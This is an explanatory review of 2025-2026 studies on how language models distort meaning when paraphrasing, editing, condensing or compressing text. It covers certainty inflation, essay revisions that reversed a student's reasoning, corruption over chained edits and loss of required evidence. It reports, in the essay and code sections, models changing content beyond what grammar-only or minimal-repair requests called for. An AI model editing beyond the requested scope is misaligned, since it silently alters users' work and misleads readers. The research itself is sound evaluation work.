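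The models strengthened hedged findings most often. Among the quarter of scientific findings with the least certainty, every model except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened between 50 and 75%. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, changed a finding that culture and peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in prescribing antibiotics to say that they heavily influence the decision. But Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already confident. When Gemini paraphrased "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact", it replaced "show" with "proves".

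Radiology sentences changed less than scientific ones. Belem and colleagues suggest that models reproduce familiar wordings of general scientific claims, many of which appeared in their training data, but have no such background on a particular patient's lungs. The prompts may also have contributed. The prompt for paraphrasing science instructed the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which makes it harder to keep a hedge unchanged. The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such rule, and the simplification prompt required the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. GPT-5.4-nano's 12.5% on simplification is about the rate at which the early judge flagged shifts between supposedly equal texts.

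The human annotators saw no radiology sentences, so the judge's accuracy on radiology is less certain. A different test, with radiologists, gave similar error rates. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, altered 300 reports and had six models summarise them for patients. The best model, GPT-5-mini, kept the right degree of diagnostic certainty in about 85% of summaries after the researchers swapped terms in the report, and in about 90% after they removed findings. When the swapped term was itself an expression of certainty, the summaries did not reflect the change in 22.3% of cases. Here too the experts often disagreed. The two radiologists' ratings matched with an F1 score of 0.53, where 1 is full agreement, and the model judge matched them about equally well.

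The science dataset also includes journalists' rewordings of the findings. The same judge found a shift in 23.9% of these, about half the rate of the best model on the news task. Belem and colleagues warn against reading this as a controlled comparison, because the journalists had other goals and perhaps more context. The selection probably also favoured the journalists, because the researchers used only findings whose news version earlier annotators had rated at least 4 out of 5 for reporting the same finding, and they did not filter the models' versions this way. Still, the figure makes it harder to argue that the models merely reproduce the average habits of science reporters.

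### Larger models and longer texts

Most of the models in the main experiment are small and cheap. The researchers also tested larger models from the same families as three of them on the news task and the radiology paraphrase, in experiments that ran until May 2026.

| Model | News: any shift | Radiology: any shift | News: firmer | Radiology: firmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.5 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 9.8 |
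| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 27.0 | 40.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 27.4 | 31.7 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 18.6 | 49.9 | 15.5 |

Larger Claude models did better on news, where the rate fell from 74.8% for Haiku to 55.7% for Opus, but barely better on radiology. GPT-5.4 changed about as many news sentences as the smallest GPT model, but mostly in the other direction, strengthening 15.1% and weakening about 31%. The general bias towards inflation that the paper describes therefore appears in the larger GPT models on radiology but not on news. The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, which might have favoured other GPT models, but the second classifier also found that GPT-5.4-mini weakened more news sentences than it strengthened.

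For longer texts, the models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts from 2020 and paraphrased or simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim with its counterpart in the new version and then compared their certainty. In the abstracts, certainty changed in 15.0 to 24.8% of matched claims, and the tendency towards greater certainty was much stronger than for single sentences. Increases were 3.1 times as common as decreases for GPT-5.4-nano and 11.3 times as common for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the X-ray reports, certainty changed in 2.0 to 5.0% of sentences, and increases ranged from as common as decreases to 4.6 times as common.

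These rates leave out cautious sentences that a summary drops altogether, because the judge then has no pair to compare. No human annotators checked this version of the judge. The researchers tested the medical version on 160 pairs with known shifts, but they also used those pairs to refine its instructions, and they call the results initial evidence.

### Whether shortening causes the effect

Changing "may have cut" to "cut" saves two words and leaves a grammatical sentence with the same subject and result, so a model shortening a text might well remove hedges first.

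Belem and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they fitted a regression that predicted inflation from the change in length, the similarity in meaning, the task and the model. Shorter rewrites were more likely to be firmer (coefficient −0.96, p < 0.001), but writing news still increased inflation compared with paraphrasing after controlling for length (coefficient 0.74, p < 0.001). Second, they looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length. For several models, about 45 to 55% of the news sentences in this group were still firmer than their sources.

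Some of that inflation must come from replacing words with stronger ones, such as "show" with "prove", which doesn't shorten the text. But a model can also cut a hedge and add words elsewhere, leaving the length unchanged. One group of scientists wrote that their studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. Qwen3 8B wrote that researchers "have discovered" this and added that it offered "new hope for advanced healing therapies". The matched-length test counts such a sentence as unshortened.

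*SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers, shows that hedging words in abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use, while assertive verbs such as "demonstrate" stayed level. This suggests that hedges were more often deleted than replaced with assertive words. It is only weak evidence about the models, because authors' habits may have changed for other reasons.

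Shortening is therefore one of several reasons claims become firmer. A model asked to shorten a text faithfully may firm up its claims both because it already does so at constant length and because firmer wording saves space. None of the sentence tasks set a compression rate, so the study doesn't show how quickly this effect grows as the length limit tightens.

### Five rewrites in a row

Text often passes through a model more than once, for example when one person condenses a report and a colleague condenses the result. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original sentence.

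In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite, and the rates then levelled off. In the radiology sentences, inflation kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. Across the models, inflation rose by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth rewrites, while deflation stayed flat. Half of the radiology sentences were selected because they were already certain, which left little to strengthen, so Claude's share among the hedged sentences is probably well above 40%.

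The hedges often weakened gradually over successive rewrites. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". In another chain, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates that the image suggested, and then infiltration that it "evidenced". Each step is small enough to look like a fair paraphrase of the one before. Once a sentence reads "are present", the next rewrite starts from text with no sign of the original uncertainty. Sentences that had become firmer than the original rarely regained their hedges.

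Belem and colleagues suggest that the fields may differ because the radiology texts had more hedges left to lose after the first rewrite. The radiology texts contained 4.84 hedging expressions per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific texts. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by comparing scientific and radiology sentences with equal numbers of hedges. In science, the number of sentences that differed from the original levelled off, but the judge's scores still moved somewhat towards "firmer" by the fifth rewrite.

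### Possible causes

Random word choice does not explain the results. When the researchers made the models always pick the most probable next word (temperature 0), distortion rose by 9 to 20%, mostly because inflation increased. Peters and Chin-Yee, however, had found that overgeneralisation became less common at temperature 0. The two studies used different models and measured different kinds of drift, so both results could be right, but lowering the temperature evidently does not always reduce drift.

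Another possible explanation is that a model strengthens claims it believes and weakens those it doubts. To test this, the researchers asked the models whether they supported each scientific claim and how certain they were, then combined the answers into one score. The score was almost unrelated to how the models had changed the claim's certainty (a rank correlation of about −0.1). This is evidence against belief being the main cause, as far as a model's answers reveal what it believes.

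Models may also have learned the conventions of each kind of writing. Claude and Gemini opened many news sentences with "Scientists have discovered" or similar, and their distortion rates were 27 and 15 points higher for news than for paraphrases. GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the source's "We find" and its verbs, and its rate rose by only 7 points. Convention is a good explanation for this extra distortion, but it doesn't explain why plain paraphrases were distorted so often.

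The remaining possible cause is training on people's ratings of answers, which Peters and Chin-Yee also proposed as a cause of overgeneralisation. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and others, which found that a bias towards confident wording appeared after such training and that raters gave expressions of uncertainty lower scores. That study looked at answers to questions, however. When a model rewords a sentence that contains a hedge, it can copy the hedge, and nobody has yet shown that the same training makes it drop the hedge instead.

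### Asking the model to preserve certainty

The researchers added instructions to the science prompts one at a time, first to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate, and finally to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the average rate of distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

The first two instructions reduced distortion somewhat, but certainty still tended to shift upward. The third, on certainty, brought upward and downward shifts roughly into balance. For paraphrases, the share of firmer sentences dropped from 26.7% to 19.4%. This balance is useful to someone studying thousands of rewrites, but the reader of a single rewrite still has about a 40% chance of getting a sentence whose certainty has shifted. Some of that 40% is probably noise from the judge. The paraphrasing prompt also still included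 an instruction to avoid copying phrases, and letting the models keep the source's hedges word for word might have worked better. The researchers never tested the certainty instruction without the other two.

They suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that alter its certainty. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) shows that how well this works depends on how much else has been reworded. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the passage still meant the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the planted change was the only one, and 60 of 77 when another model had reworded everything around the altered sentence. In one of those 60 cases, it approved the passage while describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

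Kaliutau then told the judges to check qualifications, possibility, frequency, scope and a few other points, and to reject any change in certainty. DeepSeek's approvals fell to 1 of 78. Two of the other judges approved none, but Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. The experiment included no fully reworded passages known to be faithful, so it can't show how many faithful rewrites the checklist would reject.

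## Changes of meaning in edits that were not meant to shorten

Belem and colleagues found that models often state a claim more firmly even when they keep the sentence the same length. Edits to whole documents show whether meaning also changes in other ways when a user hasn't asked for a shorter text, such as when they want only an essay's grammar fixed or a set of accounts rearranged.

### Student essays revised by people and by models

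Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. An expert commented on everything from word choice to claims and evidence, and the student then revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They used five instructions:

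| Name in the paper | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay" |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" |
| Completion | Treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

The paper describes the minimal edits as making "only necessary corrections", but the prompt didn't include that restriction. A model could have replaced every sentence with a new one of the same length and still followed the prompt. Only the grammar prompt included an instruction to edit lightly, and even that one had no instruction to leave the content unchanged.

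### What a distance between embeddings measures

To compare the revisions, the researchers used sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which serves as its position in a space where texts with similar content should lie close together. The researchers then projected these positions onto the two directions in which the essays varied most. If e(x) is the embedding of a text x, P is the projection, x₀ is the draft and x₁ is the revision, the shift is an arrow on a flat map:

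$$\text{shift} = P(e(x_1)) - P(e(x_0))$$

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were generally longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a region that contained none of the human essays. The arrows' shared direction is more revealing than their length, because 86 essays with different arguments and faults shouldn't all need the same correction.

However, distance on this map can't show what changed. Embeddings also respond to style, which the models changed a great deal. Their general revisions had 40 to 60% fewer pronouns and 57 to 90% more adjectives than the drafts. An essay rewritten in formal, impersonal prose could be far from the original even if every claim were intact. Two sentences that differ only in a "perhaps" will usually be close together, even though their meanings differ. The experts had commented on claims and evidence, so the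 students presumably changed some of both, yet their essays moved little. A useful control would be a set of formal paraphrases that human readers had confirmed to be faithful. Their distance from the drafts would show how much of the models' shift was due to style.

The two lightest instructions, for grammar edits and "minimal" edits, changed the essays by very different amounts. As measured by the embedding model MiniLM, the grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini. The "minimal" edits by the same models shifted them by 0.24 to 0.35, about five to nine times as far.

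The expert's comments also led the models to change the essays more. Measured with Google's embedding model, grammar edits without the comments shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, the shift roughly tripled, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Some of the added shift probably comes from following the expert, since a comment that an argument needs better evidence conflicts with a request to fix only the grammar. Most people who want their grammar checked don't attach a critique of their argument, and the models changed the essays least in that simpler case. The paper's abstract instead emphasises that models altered the meaning even when they had expert feedback and a request for grammar edits only.

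Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how much each revision's word frequencies differed from the draft's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are identical. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.476, and its "minimal" ones averaged at least 0.57. Claude therefore replaced more of the vocabulary when given the instruction meant to be more cautious, probably because that instruction asked for a rewrite.

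*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines the same behaviour in computer code. Researchers can plant a fault in a working program, so they know the smallest possible repair. Models often changed more than the repair required, even when the repaired program passed its tests. Explicitly telling open-weight models (those anyone can download) to preserve the rest of the code reduced these excess changes and made their repairs correct more often. None of the five essay prompts contained such an instruction, so the essay results may overstate how much a model changes when the user clearly asks it not to.

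### A grammar edit that reversed a student's reasoning

Individual edits give clearer evidence about meaning than the distances do. One student ended an essay by doubting that the United States was ready for self-driving cars. Claude 3.5 Haiku edited the passage for grammar, although the passage had no obvious grammatical error.

| Student's draft | Claude's edit | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Certainty inflation |
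| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reversed relation |
| The transition would cause "lingering tension" | The transition would also "last until production costs are reduced" | Added claim |
| No condition for becoming ready | Not ready "until we can implement them efficiently" | Added claim |

The loss of "perhaps" is the easiest change to spot, but the reversal does more damage. In the draft, the advantages are no greater than the disadvantages, which is a reason to wait. Claude swapped the two, which gives a reason to go ahead and contradicts the edit's own conclusion that the country isn't ready. The mistake may have happened while Claude was replacing the informal words "perks" and "cons" with more formal ones. The student's tentative "not now" also became a firm "not until the cars can be introduced efficiently", with the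 added assumption that they will then bring advantages.

The passage also grew from 32 words to 47, so Claude can't have dropped "perhaps" to save space. Claude may have made some of the additions in response to the expert's comments.

In another essay, the opening paragraph set out four objections to self-driving cars before siding with the cars. GPT-5-mini, asked for a general revision, reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation, and added that continued investment and deployment was "the responsible course". A request to revise gives an editor more freedom than a request to fix grammar, but the student now sounds more certain and less fair to the other side.

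Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, even in minimal and grammar edits. They base this on a qualitative reading of the essays and illustrate it with examples like these. They give no count, so it is unclear whether grammar edits reversed the argument in one of the 86 essays or in 20.

### Edits made and then reversed

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to make an edit and then undo it. This makes changes of meaning easier to count, because the correct result, the original document, is known in advance. Their test, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation, recipes and fiction. Each set has five to ten possible editing tasks.

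One document is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation called Hack Club. A task on it works as follows:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

In the new session, the model sees only the files from the first step. It can restore the original only if those files still contain all the original's information. The test therefore resembles claim recall, although a mistake in either step lowers the score. A model could score perfectly by doing nothing, but the researchers checked that the models attempted the edits.

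Let s be the original document, fᵢ an edit and gᵢ its reversal. The main experiment chained ten such pairs, or 20 steps:

$$\hat{s} = g_{10}(f_{10}(\dots g_1(f_1(s))\dots)), \qquad \text{score} = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s})$$

The function sim is different for each field. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg has no effect, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. A change of style alone shouldn't lower the score, which avoids the main problem with embeddings. General-purpose similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these specialised scores. The method suits documents with a regular structure better than essays, where the damage may be the loss of a word like "perhaps".

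### A few large errors

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of them, then the share of runs with at least one severe failure, which is a loss of 10 points or more in a single edit and reversal. The last column shows how much of the total loss came from severe failures.

| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure | Share of loss from severe failures |
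|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53.2% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points over 20 steps, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50 points. The paper describes the 25-point loss as the corruption of a quarter of a document's content. That is a reasonable shorthand, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong, because the score depends on how the researchers weighted each part of a document.

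The average also doesn't describe a typical document. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the runs had no severe failure. In the runs that did have one, severe failures took off an average of roughly 40 to 50 points per run for each of the three best models. Many documents therefore came back nearly intact, while others were badly damaged. Someone who checks two or three results and finds no errors could easily conclude that the model is safe to use without supervision.

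Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. Alterations are harder to notice than deletions because they don't necessarily make the text shorter. For example, a recipe with a wrong quantity can still list every ingredient.

Results also varied widely by field. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 steps. Python programming was the only field where most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields. The models did worse with natural-language documents such as recipes and fiction than with code. They also did worse when reorganising a whole document, for example by splitting, merging or classifying its contents, than when making local changes. Condensing a report usually involves reorganising it, though DELEGATE-52 doesn't test condensing directly.

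### Document size, number of steps and tools

Longer documents degraded more, and the gap widened with each step. With documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after two steps and 91.4 after 20. With 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1 and 59.9. On average, each additional 1,000 tokens lowered scores by 0.7 points after two steps and 3.6 after 20.

Scores after a few steps were poor predictors of scores after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two steps, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. When the researchers extended the chains to 100 steps for four models, the damage slowed but did not stop, and even GPT-5.4 fell below 60.

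In the main experiment, the models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that they didn't need, which made their results worse. Without these documents, GPT-5.4 scored 77.8 after 20 steps instead of 71.5.

All four models that the researchers tried with tools did worse than without them, by an average of six points after 20 steps. GPT-5.4 lost three points. The tools let a model search and replace or run a program instead of writing out the whole document again, but the models often wrote out whole files anyway. They also had two to five times as much text to read when they used the tools. The setup was basic, so the result is weak evidence about products built around a particular kind of document.

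Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the paper's authors wrote after it attracted attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking. The test doesn't measure whether a model completed the user's task or whether the user was satisfied, and the authors don't regard it as an argument against using AI at work. They say commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking results, using specialised tools and keeping people involved. This is plausible, particularly for errors large enough for a program to catch, but the note gives no figures for such systems.

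The scores are also becoming outdated. After 20 steps, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. More capable models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published their DELEGATE-52 scores. If the trend has continued, these newer models may lose far less than 25 points.

### Texts rewritten up to 100 times

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge how many of the individual claims in a version were supported by the original.

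In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back. The original reports that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus is fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion, and by the hundredth, the recipient is a small car. The number 50,000 stayed the same throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, so checking only the number would not have revealed these errors.

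Translation itself introduces errors, especially in languages that a model handles less well. When Llama translated news articles, accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. But texts also drifted when the models were told to rephrase them in English while preserving their full meaning. The models were small even for 2025, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so current models probably don't lose accuracy at the same rate.

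Repeated rewriting may also push texts in a particular direction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as they passed from model to model. Biases too small to notice in one rewrite grew over the chain, and texts could end up near the same "attractor", a state towards which a model tends to move any text it rewrites. The essay revisions' shift in a common direction could be an early stage of the same process, though each model revised each essay only once.

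Stricter prompts and a lower temperature both helped in the translation chains. With the temperature close to zero, Llama lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds of translation through French and then held steady. A likely reason is that, at temperature 0, a chain of rewrites typically settles on one fixed text or a short cycle of texts (*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, 2026). A text that has stopped changing can still be unfaithful to the original, because lost hedges rarely return, as Belem and colleagues found.

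## How much required evidence survives compression

Long documents take a lot of compute for a language model to process, so developers often use a compressor, which is a model or other program, to shorten them before another model works from the result. *KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether compressors keep the facts needed to answer a particular question. Each of its 4,102 cases pairs a question with a set of passages that averages about 3,100 tokens. The compressor receives both and must shorten the passages to a few sentences.

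### Evidence that is easy to lose

In 900 cases, a name in the question could refer to two different things. One question asks how many seats the Grand Harmony Party has in the body that a prime minister of Virelia is responsible to. The passages describe two countries called Virelia. The prime minister of the Republic of Virelia is responsible to the Assembly, where the party has 175 seats, and the prime minister of the Federal State of Virelia is responsible to the Congress, where it has 210. The compressed text has to keep both chains of facts to show that there are two answers and which country each belongs to.

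Another 1,364 cases contain a claim that holds only under a condition. One asks how many wildlife species live where a plant called thornvine grows. According to the passages, thornvine grows in the Virellian Highlands, and one investigator's survey in the last century put the number of species there at 45,000. Other surveys and periods give different numbers, so "The highlands have 45,000 species" leaves out a condition that the answer needs.

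The remaining 1,838 cases have three or four valid answers, which the passages cover very unequally. In one, a shopper asks about time limits for returning something bought online. The passages cover the rules in the European Union, China and Japan at length, but have only one sentence on Australia, where shoppers have no automatic right to return goods just because they changed their minds. The researchers call these one-sentence answers minority perspectives. Of the 1,838 cases, 828 are about policy and 1,010 are about science, such as competing explanations of why neutrinos have mass.

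Virelia and thornvine are made up. Man and colleagues adapted the ambiguous and conditional cases from an existing set of questions about real people and places, then replaced the names. Otherwise, a compressor that missed a fact in the passages could have supplied it from its training, and the test would have counted the fact as preserved. The science and policy questions use real facts, so some facts counted as preserved there may have come from training instead of the passages.

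### A score that allows no losses

The researchers split the evidence for each question into single claims, which they call propositions. A model judge, GPT-5.2, then checks each claim against the compressed text alone. Let z be 1 if a claim survives and 0 if it doesn't. For a case with n required claims:

$$\text{pass} = z_1 \times z_2 \times \dots \times z_n$$

A compressor can have high claim recall and still fail often, because one lost claim makes the product zero. If four claims each have an independent 90% chance of surviving, all four survive only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With eight claims, as in the longest ambiguous cases, all eight survive about 43% of the time.

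This strictness makes sense for chains of facts, because the number of seats in the Congress is little use to someone who can't tell which prime minister answers to it. But the pass rate doesn't distinguish between losing one claim and losing many. Man and colleagues looked at 991 cases that all four sizes of Gemma 4 had failed. The largest model had lost just one claim in 61% of these cases, and the smallest in 16%.

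The judge agreed with human checkers on 279 of 300 decisions, or 93%. If 7% of the claims it accepted were really missing, about a quarter of the four-claim cases that passed should have failed, because a case needs all four claims to pass. The paper doesn't report whether the judge was more often too lenient or too strict.

The check also tests only whether the compressed text supports each claim, so a text can pass despite containing false additions. For most claims, the judge is told to accept the claim if any coherent part of the text supports it, even if another part contradicts it. The paper's own definition is stricter and counts a claim as lost if the text contains anything inconsistent with it.

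### Which compressors kept the evidence

The table shows the percentage of cases in which every required claim survived. BRIEF-Pro and EXIT are purpose-built compressors. BRIEF-Pro writes new text, and EXIT picks out whole sentences.

| Compressor | Ambiguous | Conditional | Unequal, science | Unequal, policy | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.6 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
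| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.8 | 70.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43.9 | 54.5 | 63.2 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.1 | 44.6 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.9 | 37.0 | 60.3 | 22.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 23.5 | 4.1 | 34.5 | 18.6 |
| BRIEF-Pro | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| EXIT | 3.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 |

Even the best model lost required evidence in a third of cases. But if losses are independent, Gemma-4-31B's results correspond to a survival rate of 90 to 91% per claim in all four columns. It scored lower on ambiguous questions mostly because they have more claims to keep.

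Claude Haiku 4.5 passed twice as many ambiguous cases as GPT-5.4-mini but did clearly worse on science. Length may explain part of this reversal, because Haiku wrote more than GPT-5.4-mini on the ambiguous questions and less on the science ones, even though both had the same sentence limits. Length can't explain the policy results, where the two wrote equally long texts and Haiku passed nearly three times as many cases.

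The models often dropped conditions, even though the prompt for the conditional cases told them not to. GPT-5.4-mini dropped the condition in half of these cases, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of its failures on them. Gemma-4-31B dropped it in 15%, about half of its failures. The evidence on minority perspectives is less clear because the paper gives no separate survival rate for the one-sentence answers and includes no comparison version in which every answer got equal space. A failed case may have lost an answer that the passages discussed at length.

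Larger models did better within each family. Gemma 4 rose from 5.5% for the smallest version to 66.8% for the largest, and Qwen3 from 19.8% to 39.9%. But Gemma-4-12B beat Qwen3-32B, so size was not decisive across families. Larger compressors don't necessarily need more words. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that a Qwen2.5 compressor with 7 billion parameters was 1.6 times as accurate as one with 1.5 billion, and 4.6 times as concise.

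Man and colleagues also measure preservation relative to the computation used. Among general models, those with 4 to 8 billion parameters score best. But a sentence selector that passes under 5% of cases scores highest overall, so this measure is a poor guide for anyone who needs the evidence.

All the general models received worked examples and instructions written for each kind of case. Without the examples, Gemma-4-31B passed 45.4% of the conditional cases instead of 71.2%, and 40.8% of the ambiguous ones instead of 57.6%. It also wrote less, which may explain some of the drop. People who simply ask for a shorter version, with no examples, will probably get results closer to the lower figures.

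The position of facts in the source had smaller effects. In 400 ambiguous cases, the researchers varied where the passages for the two interpretations appeared. Qwen3-8B passed 43.5% of the cases when these passages were next to each other and 38.4% when they were at opposite ends of the source. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 31.1% to 26.2%. Gemma-4-E4B fell from 51.0% to 42.3% when half the source separated the passages, but recovered fully when they were at opposite ends. In nearly every arrangement, the models kept 2.5 to 10.6 percentage points more from whichever interpretation came first. The researchers ran this test only on these three fairly small models.

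### Correct answers from damaged texts

Developers usually test a compressor by having a second model answer questions from the compressed text, and they assume that the evidence survived if the answers are right. This assumption can be wrong because the second model may be able to answer without the text, or the question may not depend on what was lost.

One KEEP-Bench question asks for the county of a community called Lirion, in the state where the series *Midnight Spotlight* is set. The passages describe two series with that name. One is a drama set in Virelia, where Lirion is in Luminara County. The other is a documentary series set in Nocturnia, where Lirion is in Ecliptica County. When Gemma-4-31B compressed the passages, it kept both states and both counties but left out the words "drama" and "documentary". A reader could still give both expected answers, but would think that two records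 disagreed about a single series. Of the sixteen compressors tried on this case, ten kept both counties but lost the link between each series and its state, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 kept everything.

To test how often a model can still answer correctly when evidence is missing, the researchers had GPT-5.2 answer 200 ambiguous questions from three versions of the passages. It gave both correct answers for 94% of the questions with the originals, 96% with compressed texts that kept all the evidence, and 11.5% with compressed texts that did not. Checking the answers would therefore have caught most of the losses for these questions. But losses were easier to detect in this test because the names were invented and GPT-5.2 had to find both answers. With the incomplete texts, it got the first answer right 40% of the time and the second 27% of the time. Hidden losses are probably more common with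 real names and questions that have only one answer.

### What the results mean for faithful shortening

The general models cut the passages to roughly between a twelfth and a thirtieth of their length. No readable text that short could keep everything in the source, because any faithful shortening has a minimum length. But the compressors didn't have to keep everything, since they were given the question and told to write a "summary". There was also room for the required evidence, as the worked examples were more than twice as long as the claims they had to preserve.

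A faithful shortening has much more room, and the compressor doesn't need to work out which claims matter, but it must keep all of them. If a 3,000-token document contains 150 claims and each independently has a 99% chance of surviving, all of them survive only 22% of the time. For whole documents, claim recall is therefore more informative than an all-or-nothing pass rate.

The failure rates in KEEP-Bench can't be converted into rates for milder shortening. The kinds of mistake are more likely to carry over, because a condition, or a label such as "drama" that separates two things with the same name, takes up few words and can look like padding. The results may also understate how well the best systems do, since the test didn't include the strongest models of 2026. The only proprietary models tested were two small ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

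### Fidelity as the target length falls

Man and colleagues also halved and doubled the sentence limits. Between half and double the usual limit, Gemma-4-31B's pass rate rose from 33.3% to 71.4% on ambiguous cases and from 47.5% to 85.9% on conditional cases. Even its longest outputs were about a fourteenth the length of the source. The smallest Llama passed none of the ambiguous cases at any limit, so a higher limit helps only a model that can already identify what to keep.

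In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) tested milder compression without giving the models a question. They asked models to shorten meeting transcripts to 10%, 30% and 50% of their length, then had another model answer questions from the results. GPT-4.1-mini, which they rated the best overall of the ordinary models, scored 20%, 29% and 30%. Its texts were actually 17%, 30% and 33% of the original length, so the similar scores at the last two targets don't show that fidelity levels off above 30%.

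LLMLingua-2, a program that only deletes words, came close to the requested lengths and scored 16%, 34% and 42%. At 27% of the original length, it did better than GPT-4.1-mini did at 33%. Deleting words may therefore preserve more detail than rewriting, although the shortened text can be hard to read and ambiguous.

*Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* shows a steeper decline. Its researchers deleted words by rule and had a model reconstruct the text from the words that remained. Human raters found that 52% of the facts survived when half the text was left, 21% when 30% was left, and 3% when 10% was left. A model that can read the whole source while shortening it should do better than one reconstructing missing words.

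*Telegraph English* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to faithful shortening. A model rewrote texts in a compact notation of capitals and symbols, and keeping the information took priority over reaching the target length. The main rule was to drop only what a reader could infer from the rest. The target was a fifth of the original length where feasible, but the texts shrank by an average of 41.5%, and a few dense ones grew longer.

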